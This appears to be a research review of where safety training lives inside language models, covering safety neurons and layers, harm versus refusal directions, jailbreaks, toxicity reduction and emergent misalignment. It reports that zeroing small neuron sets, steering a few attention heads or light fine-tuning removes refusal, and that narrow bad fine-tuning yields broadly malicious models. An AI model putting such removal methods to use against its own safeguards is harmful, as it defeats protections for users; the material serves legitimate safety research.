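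Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, arrived at a smaller number. They define a neuron as a single row or column of any weight matrix, in attention or MLP. They call it a safety neuron if zeroing it changes the model's internal vectors by more than a fixed amount for every harmful query in a test set. Zeroing about 0.5% of neurons in Llama2-7B-Chat raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, while average accuracy on two tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons raised the attack success rate to 6.0%. The results for Llama3-8B-Instruction and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 were similar. In Llama2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention, which seems to contradict the transplant results.

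*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that a few adjacent layers in the middle of the network are crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. According to *Surgery* (2026), the method first compares the vectors that normal and malicious queries produce at each layer. It then scales the weights of candidate layers and uses the change in over-refusal to determine where the group begins and ends.

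| Study | Unit | How the study picks it out | Share | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Whole matrices, in blocks of layers | Copying into a base model restores refusal | Not counted | MLPs, with layers 8–11 first |
| Wei and colleagues | Single weights | Important for refusals but not for ordinary answers | About 3% of weights | Throughout the network |
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | Activation changes most with safety training | 2.9–5.7% of MLP neurons | Mostly later layers in Llama-2 and Mistral, first and last layers in Gemma |
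| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of any matrix | Zeroing has a large effect on every harmful query | Under 1% of weights | Mostly attention, in early layers |
| *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | Whole layers | Normal and malicious queries diverge there | 7 or 9 of 32 layers | Layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 in Llama-2-7b-chat |

### Where the disagreement comes from

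The two percentages are closer when both are counted in weights. In Llama-2-7b, each MLP neuron has 4,096 weights in each of three matrices, so 20,000 neurons involve about 246 million weights, or 3.6% of the model. That is near Wei and colleagues' 3%, although nobody has shown that the two sets contain the same weights.

The reported locations are harder to reconcile, because some of the methods partly determine the result in advance. Chen and colleagues applied their training only to the MLPs and looked for neurons only there, so they could not have found refusal in attention. Wei and colleagues ranked weights separately within each row of every matrix and took the same top share from each, so the weights they selected are spread through the network by design. They could still compare how much the weights for refusal overlap with those for ordinary answers, and they found less overlap in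 MLPs than in attention.

Zhao and colleagues' figure of 77% may depend on how they measured each type of neuron. Their fast method calculates how much the layer's output changes for an MLP neuron, but for an attention neuron it uses the change in how attention is divided among tokens as a stand-in. Because these are different quantities, using the same cut-off for both could let through more neurons of one type than the other.

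Their test also measures something different from a transplant. Zeroing shows which parts of an aligned model are necessary for refusal, including parts that the base model already had. A transplant shows which new weights are enough to produce refusal when the base model supplies everything else. Attention could therefore matter a great deal in the first test and hardly at all in the second. In any chat model, attention must carry the words of a request to the template's closing tokens, so damaging it could stop refusal even if safety training had changed only the MLPs.

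Zeroing can also exaggerate what a part does, because zero may be far from a neuron's usual value. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* instead replaces each activation with its average on safe queries, because zeroing can produce artefacts unrelated to safety. Zhao and colleagues found that zeroing the safety neurons in the first 10 layers was enough to end refusal almost completely in Llama2-7B-Chat and Mistral. When they worked from the top layer down, they had to zero nearly all the safety neurons before refusal collapsed. This difference may be partly because damage to early layers has more layers to spread through.

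Ranking neurons by change in activation may have the opposite bias, towards later layers. A small change in an early layer affects every layer after it, so a neuron in a later layer can behave very differently after safety training even if its own weights hardly changed. That could be why, in two of their three models, Chen and colleagues found most of the neurons they identified in later layers. *Surgery* concludes from several other methods that early and middle layers matter most for safety, which fits the transplants and the safety-layer work but not Chen and colleagues' results.

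### Do these weights serve only safety?

If the weights behind refusal did nothing else, a developer could protect them while training the model further on other tasks. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested a version of this idea for directions in weight space instead of individual weights. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

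They began with the alignment update, the difference between the aligned and base weights:

Δ = W_aligned − W_base

For each matrix in Δ, a singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. Put the top k directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U_k, and the projection onto the subspace they span is

P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

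Multiplying a later update by P_k keeps the part that lies in this subspace, and multiplying it by I − P_k keeps the rest. With k = 1, multiplying by I − P_k is the formula for removing a refusal direction, applied to weights. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the update is a single column, (5, 0), the projection is (1.8, 2.4) and the remainder is (3.2, −2.4). The squared length is 9 for the projection and 25 for the full update, so the projection keeps 36%, which the paper calls the share of energy kept.

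#### Adding only the part inside the subspace

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained each aligned model further, once on 20,000 maths problems and once on 4,000 unsafe question–answer pairs. Both updates had about as much energy in the alignment subspace as in random subspaces of the same size. If the top alignment directions were about safety, the harmful update should have had noticeably more energy in the alignment subspace than in the random ones.

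However, these directions affected behaviour more than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues added back only the part of each update that lay in the subspace, then tested the model. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, using half of the directions gave 55% accuracy in maths, against 53% for random directions. For the harmful update, the same share gave a harmfulness score of 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.78 and 1.74 for two kinds of random subspace. The researchers conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether it teaches maths or harm.

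The results are less symmetrical in some models. In Llama 2 7B, half of the alignment directions gave a harmfulness score of 2.61, against 2.09 and 2.15 for random directions, while maths accuracy was 26% against 25%. Here the alignment directions seem to have mattered more for the harmful update than for the useful one. They still don't qualify as a safety subspace, since the useful update also benefited slightly, but the difference suggests that the entanglement varies between models.

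#### Removing the part inside the subspace

The second experiment was closer to a practical defence. One training set mixed 20% harmful examples into the maths problems. Training on it raised Qwen-2.5 7B's maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96. Ponkshe and colleagues then removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace, hoping to reduce harmfulness while keeping the maths improvement. As they removed more, both harmfulness and maths ability fell. Removing the alignment directions lowered harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions, but it lowered maths ability more.

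#### Comparing the updates with one another

A safety subspace might still exist outside the top alignment directions. For the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore took the main directions of each update and measured how far they coincide. If Q_V and Q_W hold the main directions of two updates, with k_V and k_W directions each, the overlap is

MSO = ‖Q_Vᵀ Q_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

where the numerator sums the squares of all entries in the product. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For two single directions, it is the square of their cosine similarity. Two random subspaces of 100 dimensions in a space of 4,096 would overlap by about 0.02.

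Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if both worked through a safety subspace, their updates should overlap more than any other pair. This was not the case in any layer of the five models. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. Part of that overlap may be unrelated to the training content, because both updates started from the same aligned model and used the same short training recipe, while the alignment update came from a much longer and more varied process.

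The alignment update also contains everything else that turns a base model into an assistant. To isolate safety, Ponkshe and colleagues trained base models only on safe answers and repeated the analysis. The useful update then overlapped most with the safety update. However, this training lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scores 1.74. The result is therefore weak evidence of where a successful safety update would lie.

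#### Comparing activations

In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text, and compared the main directions of the resulting activations in the residual stream. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths problems.

This result is compatible with the evidence for refusal directions. The overlap measure covers many directions, so a single one hardly affects it. Two subspaces that share 99 of their 100 directions and are perpendicular in the last still score 0.99, and that last direction could determine whether the model refuses.

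Chen and colleagues found a similar mixture among neurons. They trained one copy of each model for safety and another for helpfulness, and about 15,000 of the neurons that changed most were the same in both. When they replaced these neurons' activations in the safety-trained copy with those from the helpful copy, the answers became more helpful and less safe. The reverse swap made answers safer and less helpful. Both effects appeared in all three models, so the two kinds of training seem to require different activations from the same neurons.

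### The case for a small, separate mechanism

The opposing view is that safety training may have little to teach. A base model has already been trained on a lot of text about crime and danger, and it can write a polite apology. To become safe in the narrow sense of refusing, it only has to choose between answering and declining. A few components might be enough for that choice, even if recognising harm and writing the reply use the whole network. On this view, developers could also leave those components unchanged while they train the rest of the model for something else.

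Zhao and colleagues have evidence for the first part of this view. They trained only the safety neurons of three base models, about 0.5% of the weights, on 50 examples of refusals. Across direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 5.3% in Llama2-7B-Base, and from 100% to just under 14% in Llama3-8B-Base and Mistral-7B-v0.1. Average scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly in all three models.

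So a very small set of weights can be enough to create refusal. It is less certain that these particular neurons are special, because an equally small random set might also learn to refuse, and the only way to find out is to train one. The general tests also don't measure over-refusal, so a model can keep its arithmetic scores and still refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to blow up a balloon.

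Zhao and colleagues later found that some safety neurons also matter for ordinary text from Wikipedia, which is evidence against a clean separation between safety neurons and those used for general language. When they restricted safety training to the safety neurons that were not shared, refusal survived later maths training better, but there were too few of these neurons to preserve it fully.

### Necessary weights without a safety subspace

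It can be true both that removing 3% of the weights ends refusal and that no subspace serves safety alone. Suppose a model computes

score = a × h − c

and refuses when the score is above zero. Here h is a signal of harm, a is one weight, and c is a general readiness to answer that depends on many other weights. For a harmful request with h = 3, a = 2 and c = 4, the score is 2 and the model refuses. Setting a to zero makes the score −4, so the model answers. That weight is necessary for refusal and has no effect on harmless requests, where h is zero.

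Suppose further training raises c to 7 but leaves a unchanged. The score is then −1, so the model answers the harmful request even though its safety weight is intact. The weights behind c are not safety weights in any useful sense, because they also affect how the model answers everything else. Updating them could make the model more helpful or more harmful, depending on the training data.

The methods also differ in what they can detect. Wei and colleagues excluded weights that matter for ordinary answers, so the weights they kept were bound to look fairly specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues started from the directions in which alignment changed the weights most, and a small set of weights that changed little in total would hardly show up among them. Ponkshe and colleagues' results therefore rule out a large, prominent safety subspace in the five models much more firmly than they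 rule out a few specialised weights.

### Can developers protect refusal by freezing it?

In the example, freezing a would not have helped, and the same can happen in real models. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama2-7B-chat, then fine-tuned it on small numbers of harmless instructions, which is known to weaken refusal. Freezing 48% of all weights lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 34% after 10 examples. After 50 examples, the rate was 91% with or without this freezing, and still 85% with 67% of the weights frozen. These frozen sets were many times larger than the 3% of weights whose removal ends refusal. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

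Results for whole layers are more mixed. *Surgery* describes freezing the published safety layers as an effective way to limit the damage from fine-tuning while keeping the benefits. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested this under a harsher condition, direct training on harmful examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the layers did not restore refusal. It lowered the rate of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful, though not to the original level. A matched freeze of other layers did not lower the rate, so the safety layers seem to have some special role. But the unfrozen weights changed more, on average, than they had without the freeze, as if the training had moved the damage elsewhere.

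In the same experiments, freezing layers at the top of Llama-3.1-8B made it fit the harmful examples much less well, with a training loss of about 0.4 compared with 0.13 to 0.17 in the other runs, but its refusal rate still fell to zero. A developer who freezes part of a model therefore has to test whether it still refuses, since neither intact safety layers nor a poor fit to harmful data guarantees that it will.

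## Does safety training teach a model to recognise harm or to act on it?

A model that answers a harmful request has either failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. The experiments on weights can't distinguish between these failures because they measure only refusals. To fix the first, a developer has to teach the model more about harm, while for the second it may be enough to reconnect the model's existing recognition of harm to refusal.

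The usual refusal direction can't separate the two cases either. Researchers compute it from harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, so harm and refusal always occur together in the data. Suppose the stream held only two numbers, one for harm and one for refusal. Refused harmful requests would lie at (1, 1) and answered harmless ones at (0, 0), so the refusal direction, which is the difference between their means, would point along the diagonal. A harmful request that the model answers, at (1, 0), and a harmless one that it refuses, at (0, 1), would have the same component along that diagonal. Researchers need requests like these last two, which the model handles wrongly, to find out whether there are two signals.

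### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such mistakes from chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They are a different team from the one that counted safety neurons. They read the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, where the template closes the user's turn. They had noticed that the models refused much less when the template's closing tokens were deleted, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

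At the last token of the request and the last token of the prompt, the researchers located the cluster of refused harmful requests and the cluster of answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster was closer to the requests the model handled wrongly. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered tended to lie with the other harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused tended to lie with the other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, requests grouped by whether the model answered or refused. This is not very surprising, because the model computes the first word of its answer from that position. The result at the request's last token is more informative, because harmfulness was still readable there when the model went on to do the wrong thing.

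The difference between the two cluster centres at the request's last token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, although this low similarity may partly come from measuring the two at different tokens. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the models refuse it, so refusal rates alone can't show that the directions do different things.

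To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues designed a "reply inversion task". They told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The unaltered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No". In the version about making a bomb, described in their conference slides, the unaltered model answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

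The bomb version is the better evidence. If the refusal direction meant "this is harmful", adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". The cake version is harder to interpret because "No" is both the unaltered answer and a word of refusal, so the answer would stay the same whether the refusal direction left the model's assessment of harm alone or only masked it. In the comments under their forum post, also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal. They add that the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines if it isn't instructed to choose between the two words.

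### Harm registered, request answered

The harm and refusal signals differ most clearly in jailbreaks. Across the jailbreak prompts that Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested, the refusal signal was weak overall, but the harm signal stayed strong for some kinds of prompt. They used the harm signal to build a detector that flags a request when it lies closer to the harmful cluster. On persuasion prompts that had got Qwen2 to answer, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal largely unchanged, so a model that no longer refuses such requests may still recognise them as harmful.

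*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* similarly reports that probes separated harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the answer began, even where the model then complied. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studies conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. It finds that harmfulness stays easier to read than refusal in most settings, and describes the two as partially distinct. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to answer.

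### From detection to refusal in Qwen3-8B

If a model can detect harm without refusing, some part of it must connect detection to refusal. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched for attention heads that make this connection, using harmful requests and topics politically sensitive in China. The political topics are useful because models respond to them very differently. For a companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Frank trained probes on all but one political topic and tested them on the topic left out. At the best layer, the probes were 94% to 99% accurate in four models. Yet in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of the reviewed answers, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%.

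Frank describes Qwen3-8B in the most detail. A signal that distinguishes sensitive prompts from matched control prompts forms at layers 15 and 16. At layer 17, one head, which Frank calls a gate, attends to the sensitive word and writes a small vector into the stream. On a control prompt with the same syntax, this head attends to punctuation. Several heads in layers 22 and 23, the amplifiers, then strengthen the push towards refusal. They attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to respond to what earlier layers wrote rather than to the sensitive word. MLPs also contribute in parallel.

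The gate is easy to miss. A common way to find important heads is direct logit attribution, which measures how far a head's output pushes the model straight towards certain words. Leaving out normalisation, a head that adds the vector x at the prompt's last token scores

x · (average output vector of refusal words − output vector of the normal answer's first word)

Frank took the difference in this score between sensitive and control prompts. The gate contributed under 1% of the total, but a small share is to be expected because Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and each amplifier Frank tested also contributed under 1%. The gate's rank, 292nd on 120 pairs of prompts, is more informative.

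Direct attribution leaves out any effect a head has through later heads. Suppose a gate adds 0.05 towards refusal, and ten later heads each add 1 only when the gate has fired. Direct attribution would credit the gate with about 0.5% of the total, although removing it would eliminate the whole push towards refusal.

Frank used two other tests to look for such indirect effects. One swapped a single head's activation between a sensitive prompt and its control, then measured the probability the model gave to an ordinary answer. Giving the gate its control value on a sensitive prompt closed 1.13% of the gap in that probability between the two prompts, and the opposite swap produced 0.34% of it. These effects are tiny, but when Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times, the combined effect was never as large as the one measured. Frank tested only ten shortlisted heads this way,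 so a stronger gate could exist among the others.

In the other test, a knockout, Frank removed the gate and measured the direct attribution of later heads. Their attribution generally fell but did not disappear. In Qwen3-8B, it fell in five of the six amplifiers tested. With the same procedure and a gate candidate in layer 13, it fell in three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

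The effect on what the model writes is less clear. In Phi-4-mini, human annotators judged 33 answers to harmful prompts under each condition. They counted 33 refusals from the unaltered model, 32 with the gate disabled, and 8 with ten heads across several layers disabled. So Phi-4-mini can refuse without its gate, perhaps because other heads compensate. In Gemma-2-2B, even disabling a group of heads lowered refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of 120 political prompts outright, so most of what Frank measured there is a leaning inside the model that rarely ends in refusal.

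The best evidence that a gate can affect behaviour comes from requests written in a substitution cipher. Phi-4-mini refused none of 120 enciphered harmful requests, and the detection signal was 88% weaker than for plain text. When Frank copied in the gate's activation from the plain-text version of each request, an automated count found 58 refusals.

Frank also screened nine further models from six labs, with 2 to 72 billion weights, and picked out a candidate head in each. Swapping that head's activation closed between 1.0% (Mistral-7B) and 4.7% (GLM-Z1-9B) of the gap. But a ranking always puts some head at the top, and Frank ran no knockouts in these models, so the results suggest where to look but don't show that the nine models share the circuit.

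### Heads that detect and heads that refuse

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, describe a similar sequence in six chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Guanaco and Qwen families, with 4 to 8 billion weights each. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. They define detection heads as attention heads that shift the final token's attention towards the harmful word, and refusal heads as those whose output points along the refusal direction while the model writes its answer. Safety neurons are MLP neurons that write along the same direction, using signals that attention has already delivered.

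Chu and colleagues removed up to 5% of heads, starting with the strongest detection heads, and found that the refusal heads then contributed less than they did after random heads were removed. Removing up to 3% of MLP neurons, starting with the strongest safety neurons, had a larger effect. These results support Frank's ordering, in which heads that read the content influence later heads that push towards refusal. They also show that the MLPs, which Frank had not broken down, play a definite part.

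The tests don't fully support these labels, though. An attention head that attends to "bomb" might attend to any striking word. Chu and colleagues also chose safety neurons because they write along the refusal direction, then measured the refusal heads along the same direction, so they were likely to find some effect.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied how individual attention heads behave when refusal fails. From about 10,000 attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, they kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version, which left 176 and 378 pairs respectively. About 20 heads in each model, mostly in layers 0 to 3, responded to plain harmful requests but stopped responding under attack. A similar number, mostly in layers 5 to 12, stayed active. Pushing just eight heads from the first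 group away from refusal raised the attack success rate on plain requests from about zero to 95% in Llama-3 and 82% in Llama-2. Doing the same to about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%.

Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks get round the model's safety features without erasing them. Their figures fit a weaker version of this, since much of the signal was lost under attack. Average activation in the middle layers was 28% lower than for plain harmful requests in Llama-3, and 44% lower in Llama-2. It is also uncertain whether the remaining activation was a response to harm. The heads that stayed active responded strongly to the words of the attack template, but on the words of the harmful request itself they behaved much like the vulnerable heads, so they may partly be detecting the jailbreak. Yin and colleagues also traced a refusal direction through the heads, which can mix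 harm with refusal, as the two-axis example showed.

The findings also differ on depth. The vulnerable heads that Yin and colleagues found are in much earlier layers than Frank's gates, which are at layers 13 and 17. An early head could feed a later gate, but this is a guess because the two studies share no model in their main experiments.

### What is there before safety training

If harm and refusal are separate signals, safety training may need to create both or only refusal. The experiments on weights suggest it needs to create only refusal. A base model refused many harmful requests when only its MLPs were replaced with aligned ones, so its original attention was enough to carry the relevant information to where refusal forms. Other base models learned to refuse from 50 examples, which seems too few to teach them what harm is.

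In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on activations from base and chat models in five families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. After the first few layers, the classifiers separated malicious from normal requests with more than 95% accuracy, about equally well in both kinds of model. Zhou and colleagues then converted the middle layers' vectors into words. In a chat model, the words were negative for malicious requests and positive for normal ones, while in the base model they were similar for both. They conclude that models learn the ethical concept in pretraining and that alignment ties it to a response. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise find that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts.

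However, probes can overstate how well base models recognise harm. Zhou and colleagues took malicious requests from safety benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones, so a classifier could have learned to tell the sources apart instead of recognising harm. Small samples also make probes easy to overfit. With 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers per vector, Frank could fit a probe perfectly even to random labels. The difference showed only on held-out prompts, where accuracy was about 50%, or chance, for random labels and 73% to 100% for the true ones.

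*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report by Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through 39 checkpoints. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The result was already about 0.9 near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing, because harmful prompts contain telltale words. When they used harmless prompts made by replacing only the harmful content of harmful ones, the result began at about 0.5 to 0.7 and mostly rose as training went on. So a harm signal that goes beyond vocabulary probably develops in pretraining, but a high probe score in a base model is poor evidence of it without controls like these.

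Base models also have some of the link between recognising harm and refusing. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three of them refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing a refusal direction stopped the base model's refusals, much as it does in chat models. For these two, safety training seems to have strengthened an existing link, which may have come from ChatGPT's answers in their pretraining data. LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, but often by saying it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the direction didn't stop these refusals.

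Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests how training could build the rest of the link. When a model trains on a refusal that begins with the token r, the error at the last layer has the gradient

g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the output vector for r and Wp is the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards w_r. If most refusals begin with "I'm sorry", every harmful example pushes in much the same direction, whatever the harm. In a 1-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, Labunets found that the changes produced by such steps partly match the final refusal direction. This would also help explain why Zhao, Huang and colleagues found refusal directions more consistent across types of harm than harmfulness directions.

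### What would refute this account

Researchers could check whether base models already recognise harm by training a probe on some categories of harm and testing it on others, with harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in wording and style. If the probe did no better than chance in base models but did well in their aligned versions, that would mean safety training teaches models to recognise harm.

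A base model could also have a harm signal that plays no part in the aligned model's refusals. One test would be to remove the base model's harmfulness direction from the aligned model and count refusals. If they didn't fall, and self-repair couldn't explain why, training must have built a separate detector. The nearest result so far is from Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, who added directions from different checkpoints to the finished Olmo model. Directions from late pretraining changed its refusals modestly, while those from after safety training changed them much more. This is consistent with training having kept the earlier signal and connected it to refusal, but also with training having largely replaced it.

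Even if the account passes both tests, it may hold only for familiar harms. A base model's training data includes plenty about bombs, poison and which political topics are sensitive. A rule that a developer has just invented would not be in that data, so safety training would have to teach the model both what to recognise and how to respond.

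## Do trained behaviours other than refusal have a location?

Refusal is easier to locate than most trained behaviours, because a model usually commits to it in its first few words. Developers also train models to avoid insults, give sound advice and correct users' mistakes. Researchers have tried to locate several of these behaviours, with mixed success.

### Toxic text: bypassed, not removed

In an early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues examined GPT2-medium, a 24-layer model that continues text instead of answering as an assistant. They trained it with direct preference optimisation on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. This lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

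To explain the fall, they looked at individual MLP neurons. A neuron reads the stream x with one vector, k, and writes to it with another, v. Its contribution is

σ(k · x) v

where σ is a nonlinear function that stays close to zero when k · x is negative. Some neurons had a v that promotes swear words and insults. Training hardly changed these neurons. Their vectors, like every other parameter in the model, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. The stream changed instead, because many tiny adjustments in earlier MLPs added up to a shift that made the toxic neurons fire less. For example, a neuron with k = (1, 0) fires at x = (0.5, 2), where k · x is 0.5. If training moves x to (−0.3, 2), the neuron goes nearly silent, although k and v are the same as before.

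This is why Lee and colleagues describe the toxic components as bypassed. As a check, they strengthened the input vectors of seven toxic neurons in the trained model, and its toxicity rose to 0.458, about the level before training. The model had therefore kept its ability to produce toxic text. But the check doesn't show that toxicity fell mainly because the toxic neurons became less active.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested which neurons account for the reduction by giving toxic neurons in the original model their average activations from the trained one. Changing the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reproduced 24% of the effect of training in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Training had shifted activations across all the MLP neurons, with slightly more than half contributing less to the toxic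 direction and the rest contributing more. Giving the first group their trained activations lowered Llama's toxicity from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the 0.241 that training achieved. The reduction in toxicity can therefore be traced to changes in activation, but these are spread over about half of the MLP neurons.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about preference training in general. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model at one layer raised the relative probability of the preferred answers, mostly when the layer was near the middle. A low-rank approximation, which keeps only a few directions, had nearly the same effect. However, the activations at a middle layer include everything earlier layers added, so training could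 have produced this result by changing many layers slightly, as it did in GPT2-medium.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can also make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction behind this in Qwen2.5-14B by taking the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), adding the direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

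Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied GPT-4o, a closed model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on its middle layer and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

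Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the standard version after the same supervised fine-tuning, so emergent misalignment is more than a loss of trained refusal.

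In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of similar features in four open-weight models. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In the other three models, the features chosen by meaning averaged between 2% and 5% misaligned answers, and random features 0.2% or less. Only a fifth of the chosen features worked. These were all in the middle layers, although the team examined just two or three layers per model.

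Subtracting a feature from Gemma 2 9B brought its misalignment rate close to 1%. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it after every kind of fine-tuning. A feature that can cause misalignment is not necessarily the one that a particular fine-tuning run strengthened.

### Persona vectors and their successors

Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream for character traits, originally evil, sycophancy and hallucination. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the method starts from a written description of a trait, generates answers with and without the trait, and takes the difference between their mean activations. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding activation along a persona direction induces misalignment, and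 subtracting that activation suppresses misalignment.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a chat model's default character to one direction, and finds that deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can move the model away from the assistant end of it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method finds no usable direction for controlling some traits, although a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model can recover one.

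These vectors show that a trait responds to a direction, but they don't show when that direction matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activation gave a small set of directions that existed before any bad fine-tuning.

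| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| Removing the persona directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Removing random directions throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Adding the persona directions to the original model | up to 45.4% |

Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The directions seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for expressing it, though the later intervention may have been weaker. A major drawback of the earlier intervention is that it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. It may have blocked the learning itself, not just the spread of the behaviour to other topics.

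### Is there one direction for all misalignment?

The shared direction may depend on similar training data. Soligo and colleagues found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions from differently trained models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a wider range of data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

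Format accounts for part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code for Qwen2.5-32B, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original. Nadaf also found that three separately trained models had moved in nearly the same direction, but all three had learned from bad advice, so this doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result.

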